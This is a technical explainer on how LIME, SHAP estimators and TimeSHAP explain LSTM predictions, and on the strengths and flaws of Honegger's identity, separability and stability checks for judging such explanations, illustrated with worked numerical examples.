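# Identity, stability and separability as measures of LIME and SHAP explanations for recurrent models

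## Recurrent models and how LIME and SHAP explain them

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining individual predictions of a trained machine-learning model. Each gives every input a number, called an attribution, for how much that input contributed to the prediction. Both methods are post-hoc, which means they are applied after training and leave the model unchanged. A maintenance engineer might use one to find out which sensor led a model to forecast a failure.

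There is seldom a correct explanation to compare an attribution with, and LIME and SHAP often disagree. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, therefore proposed three checks that don't need one. Identical inputs should receive identical explanations (identity), different inputs should receive different explanations (separability), and similar inputs, or inputs of the same class, should receive similar explanations (stability). Honegger tried the checks on models of tabular data, where each input is a row of a table. Other researchers have since applied them to recurrent models, which are neural networks that read a sequence step by step and carry an internal state forward. Scores on the checks depend on both the explanation method and its settings, such as the number of random samples or the value that replaces an absent input. This section therefore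 describes how the models work, then how the two methods explain them.

### How an LSTM turns a window into a prediction

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a common kind of recurrent model. Its input is a window, a fixed-length stretch of a sequence with $w$ time steps as rows and $n$ features as columns. At step $t$ the network takes in the row $x_t$ and two vectors left over from the step before, the hidden state $h_{t-1}$ and the cell state $c_{t-1}$. It then computes

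$$f_t=\sigma(W_f x_t+U_f h_{t-1}+b_f),\quad i_t=\sigma(W_i x_t+U_i h_{t-1}+b_i),\quad o_t=\sigma(W_o x_t+U_o h_{t-1}+b_o)$$

$$\tilde c_t=\tanh(W_c x_t+U_c h_{t-1}+b_c),\qquad c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde c_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vectors $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates: $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, $i_t$ how much new content is added, and $o_t$ how much of the result passes to the hidden state. After the last row, an output layer converts $h_w$ into class probabilities or a single number, such as a machine's remaining useful life. The GRU, the other common recurrent model, works similarly but has fewer gates and only one state vector.

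For example, *A Comparative Assessment of eXplainable AI Tools in Predicting Hard Disk Drive* (Amato, Ferraro and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that reads a window of a hard disk's self-monitoring attributes, such as temperature and hours of operation, and predicts which of four health classes the disk will be in at the next time step. The model stacks two LSTM layers of 128 units each. With the nine attributes shown in the paper's plots, standard layers of that size have about 202,000 weights.

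An LSTM is hard to interpret partly because it has many weights, but also because no single weight gives the effect of an input, as a coefficient does in linear regression. A temperature from step 1 reaches the output only through the hidden state and the cell state, and every later step changes both. A forget gate scales what the cell state still holds, while the hidden state feeds into all the gates and the new content. Because the gate values also depend on later readings, the same temperature can matter a great deal in one window and hardly at all in another. The 128 entries of the state also have no labels linking them to a sensor or time step. LIME and some forms of SHAP avoid these difficulties by ignoring the network's internals and examining only how its output responds to altered inputs.

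### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a simple model may imitate a complicated one well enough in the neighbourhood of one input. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits such a simple model and presents its coefficients as the explanation. For a black box $f$, an input $x$ and a family $G$ of simple models, the explanation is the member $g$ of $G$ that makes this sum smallest:

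$$\Omega(g)+\mathcal L(f,g,\pi_x)$$

The local loss $\mathcal L$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces $f$ near $x$. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ grows with the complexity of $g$, for instance with its number of non-zero coefficients. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues worked out in full, $g$ is linear and

$$\mathcal L(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

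where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. The computation runs as follows:

1. Describe the input by a binary vector $x'$, with a 1 for each component that is present (a word in a text, say, or a patch of an image).
2. Draw $N$ perturbed vectors $z'$, each of which keeps a random selection of the ones.
3. Convert each $z'$ back into a full input $z$, with some replacement value wherever a component is absent, and record the black box's answer $f(z)$.
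4. Weight each answer by $\pi_x(z)$, so that inputs close to the original count for more.
5. Pick at most $K$ components with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and fit their coefficients by least squares.

For tabular data such as sensor readings, the LIME package by default cuts each numerical column into quartiles. It draws a quartile for each column in proportion to how often it occurs in the training data, and codes the column as 1 if that quartile contains the original reading. The column's coefficient then describes how the prediction differs between readings inside the original quartile and readings outside it. If the user switches the binning off, the package draws readings from a normal distribution centred on the column's mean in the training data, unless the user sets a further option to centre it on the input. The default "neighbourhood" therefore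 spans most of the training data, and the fit is local only because LIME gives more weight to samples near the input.

If each reading in one window falls in the same quartile as the corresponding reading in another, and LIME uses the same random numbers for both windows, the two regressions share every perturbed row and differ only in the row that holds the original window. The explanations will therefore be close to identical, however much the raw readings differ within their quartiles.

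### Shapley values and the SHAP estimators

SHAP takes its attributions from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, let the inputs be the players and the prediction the payoff. Write $F$ for the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ for the model's expected output when only the inputs in the coalition $S$ are known. The attribution of input $i$ is

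$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$, the change in output when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In an example from Lundberg and Lee's user study, a sickness score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for one with neither. For the patient with both, fever adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes after the cough, for an average of 1. Cough also gets 1, and the two add up to the score of 2.

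That last property, local accuracy, holds in general. The attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the base value, which is the output with no inputs known. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with local accuracy, zero attribution for missing inputs, and consistency. Consistency means that if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, that input's attribution does not fall. LIME's usual choices of kernel and penalty violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

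The uniqueness holds only for a given $v$. A neural network needs a full input, so the absent readings must be filled in. Ideally, the filled-in values would follow their distribution given the readings that are present. In practice, most estimators treat the inputs as independent and draw the missing values from a background set, a collection of reference inputs. Independence is a strong assumption for sequences, since neighbouring readings from one machine usually resemble each other. Combining steps 1 and 3 from one engine with step 2 from another can produce a series that no engine would generate, and the attributions depend partly on the network's outputs for such series.

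The sum also has too many terms to compute directly, because $M$ inputs form $2^M$ coalitions. SHAP's estimators deal with this in different ways.

**Kernel SHAP** is LIME's regression with the kernel changed. Lundberg and Lee showed that a linear fit to the binary vectors returns exactly the Shapley values if the penalty is zero and a coalition with $|z'|$ members has the weight

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

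With six inputs, a coalition of one or five members has weight 1/6, one of two or four has weight 1/24, and one of three has weight 1/36, so small and nearly complete coalitions count most. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the attributions to add up correctly. Kernel SHAP uses only the model's outputs. By default, according to the SHAP package's documentation, it evaluates $2M+2048$ coalitions. This covers every coalition of up to eleven inputs, and the kernel estimator is exact in such small cases. A window of 30 steps and 14 sensors has 420 inputs and about $10^{126}$ coalitions, of which the default budget covers 2,888. Since version 0.47, the package also keeps only the ten strongest inputs by default, so most cells of such a window receive an attribution of zero regardless of how the network uses them.

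**Tree SHAP** works only on decision trees and ensembles of them. It follows the branches of each tree to compute exact Shapley values. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives its worst-case running time as $O(TLD^2)$ for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, compared with $O(TLM2^M)$ for the direct method. *Explainable Adaptive Tree-based Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) compares its two variants. One computes the expected outputs from the tree structure alone, and the other uses a separate set of data points as background. A recurrent network has no branches to follow, so a good result for Tree SHAP is little evidence of how SHAP performs on an LSTM.

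**DeepExplainer** is the SHAP package's estimator for neural networks, and it does look inside. It builds on DeepLIFT, a method that compares the activations for the input with those for a reference input and passes the difference in output back through the layers. For each small component of the network with input $x_j$, Lundberg and Lee define a multiplier

$$m_{x_j}=\frac{\phi_j}{x_j-E[x_j]}$$

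and chain the multipliers from the output back to the input, much as one chains derivatives. The product of an input's overall multiplier and its distance from the reference is its attribution. DeepExplainer averages the result over the background samples. The package's maintainers advise 100 to 1,000 random ones, because the cost grows in proportion to their number while the error of the SHAP base value shrinks only with its square root.

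This calculation involves a further approximation for an LSTM. Lundberg and Lee list linear components, max pooling and activation functions of one input as the components whose Shapley values are easy to solve exactly. An LSTM gate is not on this list because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the window. Even with an exact rule for the product, the chaining step would still be approximate because it treats each component as if it were linear. DeepExplainer is less accurate as a result, but it is faster and, with the background fixed, involves no random draws.

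### From a window to a list of attributions

None of these methods was designed for sequences, so someone has to decide what counts as one input. The RecurrentTabularExplainer in the LIME package does this in the simplest way. It takes the three-dimensional array that a recurrent network uses (samples, time steps, features) and flattens each window into one long row, with columns for the first sensor at step 1, the first sensor at step 2, and so on. It then runs ordinary tabular LIME, by default with 5,000 perturbed rows and at most ten columns in the explanation. The column names still record the time step, but the regression does not use it, so two neighbouring readings from one thermometer are treated as no more related than readings from two different sensors.

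Kernel SHAP also needs a flat table, so the user unrolls the window first. DeepExplainer takes the window as it is and returns an array of the same shape, with one extra dimension if the model has several classes. The raw output of both is one attribution for each feature at each step. People often sum these attributions over time before presenting them.

Suppose a model reads 3 steps from 2 sensors and predicts a remaining useful life of 40 cycles, against a base value of 60. SHAP has to account for a difference of −20 cycles, and might do it like this (the numbers are invented):

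| Time step | Temperature | Vibration | Both sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | −1 | +3 |
| 2 | −6 | −3 | −9 |
| 3 | −10 | −4 | −14 |
| **All steps** | **−12** | **−8** | **−20** |

The six attributions in the middle become two in the bottom row. The total is still −20, so local accuracy still holds, but summing hides the pattern over time, including the fact that temperature initially increased the predicted life. A second window with temperature attributions of −4, −4 and −4 would also sum to −12, so two explanations that differ at every step would be equal after summing. Summing absolute values instead gives 20 for temperature and 8 for vibration. This avoids the cancellation, but the figures no longer add up to the prediction. There is less reason to sum LIME's coefficients at all, since they need not add up to any particular value.

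In their work on hard disks, Amato and colleagues ran LIME's RecurrentTabularExplainer and SHAP's DeepExplainer, the latter with 4,000 samples, on the same LSTM. Their LIME plots name a feature and a moment, for example the temperature six steps back, while their SHAP plots show one value for each disk attribute. Distances between LIME explanations therefore compare different kinds of object from distances between SHAP explanations, and this alone can change a stability score.

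Long windows are also a problem because changing one reading among thousands barely changes the prediction. In *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023) used windows of 20 series by 160 time units, or 3,200 values. Their model was a convolutional network, but recurrent models have the same problem. They cut each series into segments and let LIME and SHAP switch whole segments on and off. One of their two schemes makes all segments equally long, and the other places the cuts so that the readings in each segment are as close as possible to the segment's mean. Each attribution then applies to a whole segment, whose boundaries depend on the scheme.

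### TimeSHAP

Flattening works when the network starts each window with an empty state, because the window then contains everything the prediction depends on. Many recurrent models instead keep their hidden state from one input to the next. A fraud detector, for example, may do this as it receives a customer's transactions one at a time. Applying Kernel SHAP to only the newest transaction would perturb that transaction but leave the hidden state unchanged, so the explanation would omit whatever earlier transactions contributed.

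Bento and colleagues addressed this in *TimeSHAP* (2020), a version of Kernel SHAP for recurrent models. It perturbs the whole sequence and runs the network through it again, so that changes in the past reach the hidden state. Write the sequence as a matrix $X$ with a row for each feature and a column for each event, and let $B$ be a matrix of the same size that holds every feature's mean in the training data. For a coalition $z$ of events, the network receives

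$$h_X(z)=X D_z+B\,(I-D_z)$$

where $D_z$ is a diagonal matrix with the entries of $z$. Columns in the coalition keep their values and the others turn into means. This gives event-level attributions, one for each time step. The same replacement on rows gives feature-level attributions, one for each sensor over the whole sequence. The method can also score single cells, one feature at one event.

A feature-level attribution generally differs from the sum over time in the table above. Both are correct Shapley values, but for different games. For example, an alarm might output 1 if the temperature is high at steps 1 and 2 and the vibration is high at step 3, and 0 otherwise, with replacement values too low to trigger it. If each reading is a player, all three are equally necessary and get 1/3 each, so temperature sums to 2/3 and vibration to 1/3. If each sensor is a player, neither can trigger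 the alarm without the other, so each gets 1/2.

Sequences can run to hundreds of events, so TimeSHAP groups the distant ones. It splits the sequence into a recent part and an older part, treats them as two players, and computes the Shapley value of the older part. It moves the split backwards from the latest event until that value drops below a tolerance, then treats all the older events as a single player. If the oldest 90 of 100 events form one block, eleven players remain (the 10 recent events and the block), and the number of coalitions falls from $2^{100}$ to $2^{11}$, or 2,048.

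Bento and colleagues found that grouping also sharply reduced the variance of the attributions and the computation needed. They tested it on a model built to detect bank account takeovers. In the sequences that the model flagged, the latest event accounted for only 41% of the score on average, so explaining the newest transaction alone would have left out more than half of the score.

The original method explains the final prediction. Some models make a prediction at every step, as when a hospital reassesses a patient each day. For these models, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) introduces IT-SHAP, which explains the prediction at time $t$ from all the steps up to $t$.

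### Where randomness enters

If an explanation method involves randomness, two runs on the same window and model can produce different explanations. Four parts of the process can cause this.

LIME draws new perturbed windows each time it runs, and different draws give different regression coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives distant samples less weight, but the nearby samples are random too. The package accepts a seed, which fixes the stream of random numbers from the moment the user creates the explainer. A second call continues along that stream, so repeating an explanation exactly requires resetting the stream between calls. The reset does not make the estimate more accurate.

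Kernel SHAP and TimeSHAP sample coalitions at random when there are too many to list. Our window of six cells has only 64 coalitions, so Kernel SHAP evaluates all of them. For larger inputs, Lundberg and Lee measured how much the estimates varied by repeating them 200 times at each sample size, on one decision tree that used all 10 of its inputs and another that used 3 of its 100. Kernel SHAP needed fewer model evaluations than the older Shapley sampling method to reach similar accuracy. Tree SHAP and DeepExplainer do not sample coalitions.

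Kernel SHAP, DeepExplainer and one variant of Tree SHAP fill in features from background samples or average over those samples, which users commonly pick at random from the training data. Reusing the same samples adds no variation between runs, but drawing new ones changes the base value and the attributions. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 1,000 reduces the error of the base value by a factor of about three.

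Solís-Martín and colleagues tried five ways to fill a segment that LIME or SHAP had switched off: zeros, ones, the segment's own mean, uniform noise between the feature's minimum and maximum, and normal noise with the feature's mean and standard deviation. The first three always give the same perturbed window when the same segments are switched off. With either kind of noise, two runs can differ even if they switch off the same segments in the same order.

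The network itself can add a fifth source of variation. Many recurrent models use dropout, which disables random units during training, and a model left in training mode gives different outputs for the same window. DeepExplainer looks for the training-mode switches in TensorFlow models and turns them off. Someone who passes LIME or Kernel SHAP only a prediction function has to turn off training mode themselves.

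## The 2018 definitions of identity, separability and stability

Honegger developed the three checks in a master's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, working with anacision, a German consulting firm whose clients wanted models that were both accurate and understandable. At the time, researchers mostly compared explanation methods through user studies, in which people saw several explanations of one prediction and picked the best. Because such studies are slow and expensive, Honegger looked for formal properties that a computer could test instead. He called them axioms and argued that they rest on human intuition about explanations.

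The axioms apply to any post-hoc method that gives features numerical scores. An object is one row of a table together with the model's prediction for it, and its explanation is the list of attributions for that row. Here $x_a$ denotes the features of object $a$, $\varepsilon_a$ its explanation, and $d$ a distance function, which the definitions do not specify. For a recurrent model, an object contains a window instead of a row.

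### Identity

The first axiom is that identical objects must have identical explanations:

$$d(x_a,x_b)=0\;\Longrightarrow\;d(\varepsilon_a,\varepsilon_b)=0\qquad\text{for all }a,b$$

If a table has no repeated rows and each row has one explanation, this formula is always true because it only compares each explanation with itself. The practical test is therefore to run the method several times on the same object and check whether the explanation changes.

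Honegger illustrates the problem with a house that a model values at 20,000 above the average. On the first run, the method attributes 10,000 to the house's size and 10,000 to its pool. On the second, it attributes 15,000 to the location and 5,000 to a garage. Someone who saw both explanations would not know why the house is expensive. Honegger adds that a method with a random element "cannot possibly be accurate", which is too strong. If an input's true Shapley value is 10, a method that returns 4 every time passes identity, while a method that returns 9.9 and then 10.1 fails, although both of its answers are within 1% of the truth.

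Honegger also allows identity to be judged from a method's documentation, without running the method. If the documentation describes a random process, the method most likely fails. It also fails if the user has to fix a seed to get the same explanation twice. This rule tests how a method works, not how much its output varies, so LIME fails whether its coefficients change in the fourth decimal place or change sign. Read literally, the rule also fails Kernel SHAP on inputs large enough for it to sample coalitions. The claim that SHAP satisfies identity therefore applies only to particular estimators and input sizes.

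A graded version appears in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020). For an explanation function $g$ and a model $f$, it averages over the inputs

$$\lVert g(f,x)-g(f,x)\rVert_0$$

where the two terms come from separate runs and the norm counts the entries that differ. Zero is a perfect score. If one of ten coefficients changes between runs, the score is 1, and if all ten change, it is 10. This separates a method with one unsteady coefficient from a method with ten, but a change of 0.0001 still counts as much as a change of 100.

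### Separability and irrelevant inputs

Separability is the converse requirement, that non-identical objects must not have identical explanations:

$$d(x_a,x_b)\neq 0\;\Longrightarrow\;d(\varepsilon_a,\varepsilon_b)>0\qquad\text{for all }a,b$$

If a model values one house at 500,000 and another at 450,000, the houses must differ in some feature, so the reasons for their prices must differ too. Honegger extends this to two different houses that the model values at 400,000 each. Both explanations may mention size and location, but at least one number in them must differ.

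That second step assumes, as Honegger states, that the model has no more degrees of freedom than it needs to represent its prediction function. In practice, this means it has no superfluous inputs. Honegger gives an example where this assumption fails. A fraud detector receives two card transactions that differ only in a weather feature, "rain" for one and "sun" for the other, which has no influence on the prediction. Separability requires different explanations because the transactions differ, but a correct method gives both the same explanation.

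For SHAP, this follows from the definition of the Shapley value. Suppose the estimator fills in absent features from a fixed background set. Because the model does not use the weather, every coalition $S$ has the same value $v(S)$ for both transactions. The marginal contributions are therefore equal, and so are the attributions. Any method that gave the two transactions different explanations would wrongly imply that the model treats them differently.

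The phrase about degrees of freedom comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), where it refers to a network's parameters. A network with more parameters than necessary can represent one function with two different sets of weights, and training may end at either. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that attributions should be the same for both, a property they called implementation invariance. Honegger applied the phrase to inputs instead, and suggested that implementation invariance and their other axiom, sensitivity, would guarantee that the assumption holds.

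They cannot do so, because they are requirements on explanation methods and the assumption is about the model. A property of an explanation cannot remove a useless input from a fraud detector. One part of the sensitivity axiom even conflicts with separability, because it requires zero attribution for any variable the function does not depend on. A method that satisfies it must give the weather zero attribution in both transactions.

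Removing superfluous inputs would not be enough either. Suppose a model predicts a machine's remaining life as $100-t^2$, where $t$ is the number of degrees by which the temperature deviates from its target. The model uses temperature, its only input, yet deviations of +3 and −3 give the same prediction, and SHAP with a fixed background gives both the same attribution. Similarly, if a decision tree ensemble splits on floor area only at 150 and 200 square metres, houses of 160 and 170 square metres fall on the same side of every floor-area split, and Tree SHAP gives them the same attributions if they agree in everything else.

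The opposite can happen with a neural network. Training rarely sets a weight to exactly zero, so even if an LSTM has learned to ignore the weather, its output may still change by a millionth when the weather does. The two explanations then differ very slightly, which is enough to pass. Rounding the attributions to three decimal places before comparing them would make the same pair fail.

Randomness also helps a method satisfy separability. If LIME draws fresh random numbers for each object and the user keeps every decimal, two explanations will hardly ever be identical, even for the two card transactions. The same randomness can make the method fail identity. Summing attributions over time can make a method fail separability, because different explanations may have equal totals.

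### Rank stability, for regression

Honegger adapted the third axiom from the idea of a stable learning algorithm, whose predictions change little when the training data change slightly. The axiom requires that similar objects have similar explanations, and that the difference between explanations should grow with the difference between objects. Two similar houses valued at 500,000 and 501,000 should have similar explanations, while a house that costs twice as much as another should have a substantially different explanation.

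The formal version depends on the model's task, although Honegger uses the word "stability" for both. The names rank stability (for regression) and cluster stability (for classification) keep them apart. Rank stability uses two tables of distances. $D_Z$ contains the distance between every two objects, each taken together with its prediction, and $D_E$ contains the distance between every two explanations. Column $j$ of each table lists the distances from object $j$ to all objects. The requirement is

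$$\rho_j=\rho\bigl(D_{Z_j},D_{E_j}\bigr)>0\qquad\text{for every object }j$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces the values in each list by their ranks and measures how well the two orders agree. Without ties, and with $D_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of item $i$ among $n$ items, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i D_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means that the orders are the same, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

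Take an object A and three others, with invented distances from A:

| Other object | Input distance | Explanation distance | Input rank | Explanation rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho=1-12/24=0.5$, and A passes. The nearest object has the nearest explanation, but C and D are in the wrong order.

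As written, however, each column also includes the object's distance to itself. That distance is zero in both tables, so it adds a pair of ranks that always agree. With A included, there are four items, the sum is still 2, and $\rho=1-12/60=0.8$.

Including the self-distance can turn a fail into a pass. If the explanation distances were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the most similar object would have the least similar explanation. The correlation would be −1 without the self-distance and +0.2 with it, so A would pass even though the order is the exact opposite of what the axiom is meant to require. With three other objects, the check cannot fail if the self-distance is in the list, because all six possible orders of the explanation distances pass.

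This effect fades as the sample grows. With $m$ other objects and no ties, including the self-distance changes a correlation $\rho$ to

$$1-(1-\rho)\,\frac{m-1}{m+2}$$

For a full reversal, this gives 0 with four other objects, which no longer passes. It gives −0.5 with ten and −0.94 with a hundred. A test on thousands of objects is hardly affected, but a demonstration with a handful of windows has to leave out the diagonal of the tables.

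A second weakness is the low threshold, which a larger sample does not fix. If the explanations were assigned to the objects at random, A would pass half the time, because three of the six orders in the example have a positive correlation when the self-distance is left out. With more objects, the correlations cluster more tightly around zero, but about half are still positive. The share of objects that satisfy rank stability therefore has a chance level of about 50%, not 0%. A single random assignment can also give a share well away from 50%, because the columns are not independent. An outlying object is far from nearly all the others, so the explanation it happens to receive can shift many correlations in the same direction.

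The coefficient is more informative than whether it passes. Among 5,000 objects, correlations of 0.02 and 0.9 both pass, though the first indicates almost no relationship. Honegger does say that values closer to 1 are better.

Even a correlation of 1 does not guarantee that similar inputs have similar explanations, because ranks discard the size of the distances. If three objects lie at distances of 0.01, 1 and 2 from A, and their explanations lie at distances of 50, 51 and 52 from A's explanation, the orders match perfectly, even though the nearest object is almost identical to A and has a very different explanation. The sensitivity measure in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* would detect this difference, because it takes the average or largest distance between an input's explanation and those of its neighbours within a chosen radius. Rank stability compares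 each object with the whole data set, so most of the pairs it uses are not similar objects.

The choice of distance also matters, particularly for sequences. The usual Euclidean distance compares two windows cell by cell. For one sensor and four steps, the windows (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0) show the same oscillation shifted by one step, but they are a distance of 2 apart. A flat signal of 0.5 is only 1 away from each. An engineer might well call the two oscillations similar and the flat line different, but a rank-stability score based on this distance counts the flat line as the closer match.

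### Cluster stability, for classification

When the model predicts a class, Honegger keeps identity and separability as they are and replaces the rank correlation with clustering. An algorithm sorts the explanations into as many groups as there are predicted classes, without seeing the classes. Objects with the same predicted class must then have explanations in the same group. With $p$ for the prediction function, $c$ for the clustering function, $\lambda_i$ for a class and $\bar c_i$ for the cluster that belongs to it:

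$$p(x_a)=\lambda_i=p(x_b)\;\Longrightarrow\;c(\varepsilon_a)=\bar c_i=c(\varepsilon_b)\qquad\text{for all }a,b$$

The argument is that members of a cluster are generally similar, so explanations in one cluster must be similar too. In the fraud example, one cluster should contain the explanations for all transactions the model classifies as fraudulent, and the other should contain the rest. Inputs enter the formula only through their predicted class. Rank stability measures whether closer inputs have more similar explanations, while cluster stability measures whether explanations group by predicted class, so one score cannot replace the other.

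To measure agreement, Honegger uses the Jaccard similarity, the number of elements that two sets share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The similarity is lower when a cluster leaves out explanations from its matching class or includes explanations from other classes. If a model predicts a particular failure for 10 objects, and the matching cluster contains 9 of their explanations and nothing else, the similarity is 9/10. If the cluster also contains three explanations from other classes, the similarity falls to 9/13, or 0.69.

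A separate score for each class matters because failures are usually rare. Suppose a model predicts "no failure" 98 times and "failure" twice, and a clustering algorithm puts a single "no failure" explanation in one cluster and the other 99 explanations in the other. Then 97 of the 100 explanations are in the right cluster, which looks excellent. The Jaccard similarity for "no failure" is also 0.97, but for "failure" it is 0.

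Honegger describes two kinds of clustering algorithm. Agglomerative hierarchical clustering starts with each explanation in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until the desired number remains. Closeness can be defined in several ways. Single linkage uses the smallest distance between any member of one cluster and any member of the other. Ward's method merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. Honegger preferred single linkage because, ties aside, it is guaranteed to find one of a set of optimal solutions. In the thesis's experiments, however, it put all but four explanations into one cluster, so Honegger switched to Ward's method.

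The other algorithm, k-means, starts from $k$ centres, assigns each explanation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its members, and repeats until nothing changes. The result depends heavily on where the centres start, so Honegger places each starting centre at the average explanation of one predicted class. This also determines which cluster corresponds to which class, but it gives the algorithm information about the grouping it is supposed to find.

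The choice of algorithm can decide the outcome even when the explanations are exact. Suppose a model predicts failure if the temperature, the vibration or both are high, with "high" coded as 1 and "normal" as 0. If SHAP uses a background in which both are normal, the attributions for temperature and vibration are (1, 0) when only the temperature is high, (0, 1) when only the vibration is high, and (0, 0) for a healthy machine. The attributions for the two kinds of failure are $\sqrt2$ apart, but each is only 1 away from those for a healthy machine.

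If the data contain many machines of each of these three kinds, hierarchical clustering into two groups will merge one kind of failure with the healthy machines, whether it uses single linkage or Ward's method, so the explanations violate cluster stability. If the two kinds of failure are equally common, k-means starts with centres at (0.5, 0.5) for failures and (0, 0) for healthy machines. Both kinds of failure are closer to the first centre, so every explanation ends up in the right cluster and the score is 100%.

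A model can predict one class for several different reasons, and accurate explanations will reflect them, so the low score in the first case is not due to a flaw in SHAP. Cluster stability tends to be higher for models that have one typical reason per class and for explanation methods that fail to separate the reasons.

### Checks for large data sets

A full distance table for 200,000 objects has 40 billion entries, or about 320 gigabytes at standard precision. Honegger therefore offers versions of the checks that need less computation. For identity, one can run the explanation method repeatedly on some of the objects or read its documentation. For separability, one generates explanations for a representative subset with no duplicate objects and searches for duplicate explanations. For stability, one can cluster with k-means, which needs no distance table.

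One can either compute rank stability on a random subsample or divide the predictions into bins, treat each bin as a class, and proceed as for classification. Binning replaces rank stability with cluster stability, and the result depends on the bin edges. If the first bin runs from 0 to 50 cycles of remaining useful life, two nearly identical engines with predictions of 49 and 51 cycles should have explanations in different clusters, while engines with predictions of 1 and 49 cycles should have explanations in the same cluster.

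The separability formula compares pairs of explanations, whereas the shortcut of searching for duplicates counts individual explanations. Suppose 1,000 different objects include 50 pairs with matching explanations, involving 100 objects in all. The 1,000 objects form 499,500 pairs, so 99.99% of pairs satisfy the axiom, but only 90% of objects have a unique explanation. Both ways of counting are in use. The catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes the score as the fraction of instances or of pairs with different explanations, so a separability percentage means little unless its unit is stated.

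Subsampling makes the count of duplicates even harder to interpret. A sample contains a matching pair only if it includes both members, which happens for about one pair in 400 in a 5% sample. A random sample of 50 from the 1,000 objects would usually contain no duplicates and score 100%. Comparing two methods or two models by this count therefore requires samples of the same size.

### Separability and class separability

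Honegger's separability is satisfied when no two different objects share an explanation, even if the explanations of all classes are thoroughly mixed. It does not measure how well the explanations of different predicted classes, such as failure and normal operation, form distinct groups. That property is class separability, and among the three axioms, cluster stability tests it.

A method can score well on stability and poorly on separability, or the reverse. If a method gives every failure the explanation (1, 0) and every healthy machine the explanation (0, 1), cluster stability is perfect. But with 50 machines of each kind, 2,450 of the 4,950 pairs consist of different objects with the same explanation, so separability holds for only about half of them. A method that returned random numbers would score well on separability because it would produce hardly any duplicates, but poorly on stability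 because its explanations would not group by class.

*A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) lists separability in Honegger's sense, next to identity. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* uses a graded version of the same sense. It averages the number of attributions that differ between the explanations of two different inputs, so explanations that differ in one entry score lower than explanations that differ in ten. Treating a higher score as better is debatable, because if two windows differ in a single reading, an explanation that changes in every cell is not obviously preferable to one that changes in a few.

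Other papers use "separability" differently. In *Learning by Self-Explaining* (2023), it means how well explanations distinguish the classes. The test trains a linear classifier to predict an image's class from its explanation, then measures the classifier's accuracy on unseen explanations. The labels are the true classes, whereas cluster stability uses the predicted ones, so the model's mistakes can also lower the score.

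*Agree to Disagree* (2021) compares explanations of the same input from differently trained versions of one model. It calls the average difference between them "explanation separability". A high value is bad because it means that the explanation depends on which version is used. Honegger's identity check would not reveal this, as it repeats the explanation for a single trained model. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) instead checks whether the selected features within one explanation stand clearly apart from the rest. Whether a high separability score is good therefore depends on whether it compares inputs, classes, models or features.

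### Necessary conditions and degrees of fulfilment

Honegger calls the axioms necessary but not sufficient for interpretability. In the thesis's account, an interpretable explanation must be accurate, understandable and quick to grasp, and a method can produce one only if it satisfies the axioms at least in part. Satisfying them does not guarantee such an explanation, because interpretability remains partly subjective.

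The claim that the conditions are "not sufficient" is right for accuracy as well as for interpretability. None of the formulas compares an attribution with what the model does when that input changes, so an explainer could pass without using the model. The claim that they are "necessary" is harder to defend, because accurate explanations of the two card transactions violate separability, and accurate explanations of the overheated and shaking machines can violate cluster stability. In these cases a method could raise its score only by becoming less accurate.

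This is less serious if the axioms are treated as "soft" criteria, as Honegger advises. On this reading, ten violations in twenty thousand cases are no reason to say that a method breaks a rule. It is more meaningful to report a degree of fulfilment, for example 100% for the first axiom, 95% for the second and 90% for the third. An occasional irrelevant input then lowers a method's score by a fraction of a percent instead of disqualifying it.

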